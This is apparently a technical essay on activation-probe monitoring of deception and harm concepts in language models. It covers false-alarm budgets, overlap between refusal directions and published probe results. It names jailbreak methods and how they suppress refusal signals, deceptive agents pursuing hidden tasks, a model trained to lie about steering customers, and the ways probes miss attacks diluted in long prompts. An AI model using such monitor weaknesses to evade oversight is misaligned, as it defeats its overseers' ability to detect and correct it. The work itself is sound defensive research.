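In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) give conditions for perfect nonlinear erasure. They train an encoder that turns each activation into a code, and a decoder that rebuilds the activation from the code and the concept's value. If the code is statistically independent of the concept, no probe of any kind can recover the concept from it. If the decoder also makes no errors, the code retains everything else in the activation. Training on finite data may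 not satisfy either condition.

The theorem also assumes that everything else in the activation is independent of the concept. If it isn't, the information to be preserved helps predict the concept, so no method, even a nonlinear one, can completely erase the concept and preserve everything else. Unlimited stream width would eliminate superposition but not this conflict.

Other exact results also need strong assumptions. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives how much information can survive perfect erasure, but the eraser it proposes assumes finitely many possible activations, and their distribution may be hard to estimate from little data. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that reliably blocking every nonlinear probe without damaging the representation requires detailed knowledge of how the data arose. They point out that, in the worst case, a concept could be encrypted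 in the activations, and finding it would be as hard as breaking the encryption.

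## Monitoring many deception and harm concepts at once

A safety team can watch for deception, sabotage and help with weapons by using a probe for each concept and raising an alarm whenever a reading crosses a threshold. Every probe adds false alarms. To keep the total constant as the number of probes grows, each probe has to become more reliable, and the geometry of the residual stream limits how reliable it can be.

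### A false-alarm budget

Suppose $M$ monitors each read one concept with a gain of 1 and raise an alarm when the reading exceeds a threshold $t$. None of these concepts is present, but $k$ other features are active, each with value 1. If their directions behave like random ones, interference has a typical size of $\sqrt{k/d}$, and the chance that it pushes a given reading above $t$ is at most $e^{-dt^2/(2k)}$. The expected number of false alarms per token is then at most $M$ times this. It stays below a chosen rate $\alpha$ if

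$$k \le \frac{d\,t^2}{2\ln(M/\alpha)} .$$

With $d=4096$, $t=0.5$ and $\alpha=10^{-6}$ (one false alarm per million tokens), the formula allows 37 active features for a single monitor, 24 for a thousand monitors and 18 for a million, all rounded down. The number of monitors has little effect because it appears only inside the logarithm. Doubling the monitors from 1,000 to 2,000 lowers the permitted $k$ by about 3%.

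Activity matters far more, as the expected numbers of false alarms per token at a width of 4096 and a threshold of 0.5 show. These numbers were calculated with a normal distribution, which is less pessimistic than the formula.

| Active features | 1 monitor | 1,000 monitors | 1,000,000 monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 50 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.003 | 3 |
| 100 | 0.0007 | 0.7 | 690 |

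Doubling the number of monitors doubles the false alarms, but doubling the number of active features, $k$, from 25 to 50 multiplies them by almost 40,000. Estimates of $k$ from SAEs range from about 50 to 300. Over that range, the expected number of false alarms from 1,000 monitors rises from 0.003 to 32 per token (calculated), so predicting the false-alarm rate of a large set of monitors requires a good estimate of $k$.

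A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real cases. With 100 active features, 1,000 monitors would need a threshold of about 0.94 to keep their combined false alarms to at most one per million tokens. Each monitor would then miss about a third of the tokens on which its concept is active with value 1, compared with 0.07% at a threshold of 0.5 (calculated).

Some models accept prompts of a million tokens, so a rate of one false alarm per million tokens still allows an average of one in each prompt of that length. To reduce this to one per hundred such prompts, a team with 1,000 monitors would have to assume at most 20 active features instead of 24 (calculated).

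### How many monitors a team might need

Researchers sort harmful requests and deceptive answers into tens of categories. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, distinguish 11 kinds of request that a model may refuse, drawn from four benchmark datasets. The training data in *Telling FIBS* consists of 28 families of true and false statements that differ in topic or format. With one monitor per category, the formula allows 31 active features for the 11 kinds of request and 29 for the 28 families (both calculated). It would still allow 27 (calculated) with a separate monitor for each of the nearly 100 deception directions that Boxo and colleagues found in one model.

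Safety-relevant concepts are not a random selection, so the interference between them may not be random either. If it were, a team could monitor every category on such a list almost as easily as a single one.

### Overlap among safety directions

Joad and colleagues measured a direction for each of their 11 categories in Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. For each category, they averaged the model's activations over at least 32 prompts that it should decline and subtracted the average over the same number of harmless prompts. The cosines between the resulting directions ranged from −0.06 to 0.92, with a mean of 0.55 (calculated from their table). Two random directions in this model, which has a width of 3,584, would typically have a cosine of 0.017 in absolute value.

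| | Help with crimes | Unqualified advice | Unsupported request | Incomplete request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Help with crimes | | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Unqualified advice | | | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Unsupported request | | | | 0.63 |

Suppose each of the 11 directions has its own monitor, which projects the residual stream onto that direction and fires at a threshold of 0.5. A request for help with a crime, active with value 1, would set off its own monitor and seven of the other ten (calculated).

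Sampling error explains little of the difference between categories. When Joad and colleagues re-estimated a refusal direction from small random samples, its average cosine with the direction from the full data was above 0.9. The method may explain more of the high cosines between categories. Most categories share one pool of harmless prompts, and subtracting that pool's average from unrelated category averages produces cosines of about 0.5 if all the averages are equally far from a common centre. This can't be the whole explanation, because some directions with a shared pool have cosines as low as 0.13. The direction for needless refusals, which Joad and colleagues handled separately, has a cosine of 0.72 with the one for help with crimes.

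Adding any of the directions to the stream also made the model refuse more requests, including harmless ones. The manner of refusal varied with the direction, such as citing a policy or asking for missing information. An alarm along the "hate speech" direction may therefore indicate that the model is about to refuse, but not why.

The overlap can also depend on the layer. In *HARC*, the harmfulness and refusal directions of Llama-3.1-8B are closest around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular at layer 27. Monitors for the two at layer 27 therefore give separate information, which helps to identify jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's safety training:

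- DAN, which asks the model to play an unrestricted character, leaves the harmfulness signal active but suppresses refusal.
- PAIR, which rewrites a request until it succeeds, does the opposite.
- CodeAttack, which hides the request in computer code, suppresses both.

These readings come from the prompt. Once the model starts answering, both signals return strongly for DAN and PAIR and more weakly for CodeAttack, so monitors should read the answer too.

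Training can undo this separation. *HARC* introduces a method that trains a model to activate both directions together on harmful requests. This lowered the average success rate of four attacks on Llama-3.1-8B from 43% to 9%, but it also brought the two directions closer together in the trained layers, 25 to 28, so two monitors in those layers would be less independent.

### What correlated alarms change

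A single close neighbour can use up most of the false-alarm budget. If a feature that overlaps the probe by $\rho$ is active with value 1, it raises the reading by $\rho$ and leaves only $t-\rho$ for everything else:

$$k \le \frac{d\,(t-\rho)^2}{2\ln(M/\alpha)} .$$

With 1,000 monitors, one active neighbour with an overlap of 0.13 lowers the permitted number of other active features from 24 to 13, and one with an overlap of 0.3 lowers it to 3 (calculated). Anthropic found a cosine of 0.13 between unsafe code and "hateful" in Claude Mythos Preview. One active neighbour with that overlap lowers the permitted number more than increasing the number of monitors from a thousand to a million does.

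A probe can avoid the neighbour by being perpendicular to it, but the probe vector then has to be longer, and the permitted $k$ is multiplied by $1-\rho^2$. At an overlap of 0.5, that leaves 18 of the 24 features. At 0.92, the cosine between hate speech and help with crimes, it leaves 3 (calculated). A team could detect that one of these two concepts is present much more easily than it could tell which one.

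Correlation between monitors changes how false alarms are spread over the text, but not their expected number. With 100 active features and 1,000 independent monitors, half of all tokens would have at least one false alarm (calculated). If the monitors instead formed 100 groups of ten that always fired together, only 7% of tokens would have any false alarms (also calculated). Each of those tokens would have at least ten, but reviewers would have fewer tokens to check.

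Several alarms at the same place could also mislead people, because they seem to confirm each other. If two probes lie along perpendicular directions, only about 1 in 1,500 false alarms on one would coincide with a false alarm on the other. If the cosine between the probes is 0.92, nearly half would, because the same interference affects both. These figures are calculated for 100 active features.

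### Error rates of real probes

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote the training examples, and the test data came from six other datasets, most of them made up of real conversations. The best probe took a weighted average over tokens, using learned weights. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 43% of high-stakes cases. The best language-model monitor caught 55% but used up to a million times as much compute.

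In ordinary use, most alarms at these rates would be false. Half of the test cases were high-stakes, but if only 1 in 1,000 real conversations were, about 4% of the probe's alarms would be correct (calculated).

The number of monitors also matters more for such a probe than the budget formula suggests. If a team ran 11 probes of this quality and wanted false alarms on only 1% of conversations in total, each probe would catch about 17% of its cases. With 1,000 probes, each would catch about 2%. These calculated figures assume that the scores of high- and low-stakes conversations follow normal distributions with equal spread. The logarithm keeps the effect of extra monitors small only if the signal is many times larger than the noise, because the threshold can then rise a little without losing real cases.

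Google DeepMind's work on Gemini shows how much a probe's performance depends on the length of the text. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes Google has since deployed. They trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on similar requests hidden in very long prompts made of computer code. The harmless long prompts used for comparison averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The results depended on how each probe combined its readings of individual tokens.

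| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average of a linear probe | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Maximum of a linear probe's moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Learned weights, trained on short prompts | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Learned weights, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Maximum over ten-token windows with learned weights | 3.0% | 1.2% |

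Averaging a probe's scores over a long prompt dilutes a short attack among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. Taking the maximum score avoids this, but then any one of those tokens can trigger a false alarm, which raises the risk much as adding that many monitors would.

*Telling FIBS*, a paper from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, presents what its researchers believe is the largest deception dataset so far, with 163,016 transcripts labelled by whether the model's last answer contained a statement it had reason to believe was false. The researchers trained probes on 152,980 of these transcripts and used them to monitor AI agents in SHADE-Arena and BashArena, test environments where an agent performs an ordinary task and, in some runs, also follows instructions to pursue a hidden one. The strongest probes reached AUROCs of 98.7% and 98.0%, compared with 97.7% and 97.6% for the best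 language models that monitored only the agents' actions.

The advantage was larger at a strict threshold. With 1% of innocent steps flagged, the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after an agent had begun its hidden task than a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3 did. The researchers set the thresholds on the test steps, so a deployed probe might flag more than 1% of innocent steps. Even at 1%, an agent that takes 50 innocent steps would have a 39% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent (calculated). *Telling FIBS* names false positives as a likely problem for deployment.

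### Interference, labels or a shift in the data

None of these experiments was designed to isolate interference, but random interference is far too weak to explain the errors of McKenzie and colleagues' probe. In a calculation using Llama-3.3-70B's width of 8,192 and 300 active features of value 1, a probe along a random direction would miss only 0.2% of cases at a false-positive rate of 1%, whereas the real probe missed 57%. By the same calculation, random interference would cause that many misses only if there were about 1,800 active features, or if the concept were only 0.4 times as strong as the 300 other features.

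A shift between training and test data is a better explanation. When McKenzie and colleagues added just 32 examples from the test setting to the training data, the probe improved significantly, and with more examples it outperformed the best prompted language model. The long-prompt results of Kramár and colleagues also support this explanation. Their probe with learned weights missed 88% of long attacks after training on short prompts but only 1.3% once its training included long ones, although the model and its residual stream were unchanged. The probes in *Telling FIBS* were still improving when the researchers ran out of training data.

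But distribution shift and interference overlap as causes. A trained probe cancels interference from features in its training data, so some of its error on unfamiliar text comes from features it never learned to cancel. Training on examples from deployment may help by teaching the probe to cancel those features. To distinguish the two causes, one could run an SAE on the false alarms and add up what each active feature contributes to the probe's reading. If related concepts account for most of the excess, interference is the cause.

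The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.7% of harmless short questions about cybersecurity. Interference between related concepts could contribute to these false alarms. But some of the questions must also be hard to judge, however well the residual stream separates the concepts, because Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classified the prompts by reading their text, flagged 14.1% of the same questions.

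Wrong labels limit what any of these tests can measure. *Telling FIBS* estimates that 0.74% of its training labels are wrong. If 0.74% of the answers labelled honest in a test set were actually deceptive, a perfect probe would appear to have a false-positive rate of 0.74%. Kramár and colleagues suspect that labelling errors account for some of their probes' mistakes. McKenzie and colleagues discarded cases that GPT-4o rated ambiguous, so their tests leave out many of the borderline conversations that a probe would be applied to in deployment.

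Tests with labels this noisy therefore cannot verify a rate of one false alarm per million tokens. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher, a team would also have to see no false alarms in about three million independent tokens of harmless text. If 1,000 monitors split that rate equally, testing one of them would take about three billion tokens (calculated).

Rounding also adds a small error. A computer may round the same activations differently depending on how many requests it processes together. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, tested the effect on probes for sentiment and spam in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. When the text was identical, only 0.076% of verdicts changed. But rounding sometimes also changed a word the model generated, and the rest of the text could then differ. Where the text had diverged, 12.9% of verdicts changed. Most of the instability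 thus came from differences in the text.

### Averaging over tokens and comparing answers

If interference were independent from one token to the next, averaging over $n$ tokens would reduce it by a factor of $\sqrt n$. Averaging over ten tokens would then allow ten times as many active features for the same interference. But if the concept is active on only $m$ of the $n$ tokens, its average signal shrinks to $m/n$ of its single-token strength, so averaging helps only when $m$ is greater than $\sqrt n$. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a request shorter than about 950 tokens would be harder to detect in the average than on a single token (calculated). Averaging over short windows avoids this problem but reduces interference less. In practice the reduction may be much smaller, because a topic stays active over many neighbouring tokens and interferes with all of them in the same direction.

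*Telling FIBS* removes some of this persistent interference by subtraction. After each step, the method inserts a question such as whether the agent did anything the user had not asked for. It runs the probe once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and uses the difference between the two scores. Features of the earlier text that affect both scores equally cancel out.

Unlike using a simple probe, asking the model a question requires it to process additional text. If every concept needed its own question, this extra processing would grow in proportion to the number of monitors. The question's wording also matters. In BashArena's long episodes, a general question produced false positives, so the researchers asked specifically about a hidden side task.

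### Joint calibration and nonlinear probes

A team can also set the thresholds for all its monitors together. It runs the monitors on a large amount of harmless text, scales their scores to make them comparable, and records the highest score on each token. It then chooses a threshold that the highest score exceeds only at the permitted false-alarm rate. This requires no assumption about how the monitors are correlated, because monitors that fire on the same token count as one false alarm.

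The gain is small because the permitted number of active features depends only weakly on the number of monitors. If 1,000 monitors behave like 100 independent ones, the permitted number rises only from 24 to 27 (calculated). The greater benefit is that the threshold reflects interference in real text, for which random directions may be a poor guide. But the calibration holds only for similar text, and the team has to repeat it when the model or its users change.

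Joint calibration doesn't identify which concept caused an alarm. When directions are as close as those for hate speech and help with crimes, it may be better to report a broader category first. Joad and colleagues grouped their 11 directions by similarity and found two main clusters, one for content that breaks a policy and one for requests that are incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. A monitor for each cluster would give less specific warnings but avoid the hardest distinctions.

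Nonlinear probes can use combinations of features that a linear probe cannot separate. In *Telling FIBS*, their benefit varied between models. On Kimi K3 in SHADE-Arena, a set of linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.89, while two nonlinear designs that combined information from several layers and tokens reached 0.98. On the other larger models, all the designs were within 0.05 of one another. Because the better designs also read more of the activations, the comparison does not show how much the nonlinearity contributed.

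Kramár and colleagues found that a probe's design affected its error much more than its random starting point did. Their combined error score gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. The score was 0.064 for a typical run of the averaged linear probe and 0.025 for a typical run of the best design. Training each design from 100 random starting points and keeping the run that did best on separate validation data typically improved the score by only 0.003. These probes still take little compute to run, but finding a good one takes more training and more varied data.

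### A second check by a language model

False alarms matter less if they only trigger a closer look. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that a first-stage probe could therefore run at a false-positive rate of 20% to 40%, because it catches far more high-stakes cases than at a lower rate. In their tests, they sent the cases with scores nearest the middle to a language model and averaged its score with the probe's. With the same amount of compute, the combination did better than either method alone, even with some language models that were weaker than the probe, so the two methods must make partly different mistakes.

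Kramár and colleagues use a similar system with two thresholds. The probe alone classifies prompts when its score is very low or very high, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the rest. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini gave a lower error than either classifier alone, although the uncertainty was large. Because a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier, almost all of the system's cost comes from the prompts sent to Gemini.

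The more monitors run at once, the fewer texts each can flag before too many need a second check. If at most 8% of texts can go to a language model for that check, 11 independent monitors could each flag about 0.8% of texts, which is close to what current probes achieve on ordinary traffic. A thousand monitors could each flag only about 1 text in 12,000 (calculated). Grouping related monitors reduces the number of second checks, as does checking each text only once however many monitors flag it.

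Rereading the text can help only if the text shows what is wrong, and it may not. *Telling FIBS* trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny this when asked. An honest model could give the same denial word for word. The paper's probe caught 94% of the false denials and flagged 2% of honest ones. A language model that saw only the conversation would have no basis for confirming these alarms, and might dismiss them.

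Such cases call for a second check that also uses the activations, such as translating them into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The descriptions revealed cases in which the activations encoded a belief that the model was being tested, but its output did not mention it.

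This method does not require a team to list every concept in advance, so a fixed number of monitors does not limit what it can find. But a language model has to generate text for each description, so the method is better suited to checking selected activations than every token.

Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that monitoring models through their internal activity had become more urgent because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. However, Lindsey does not consider the translation tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
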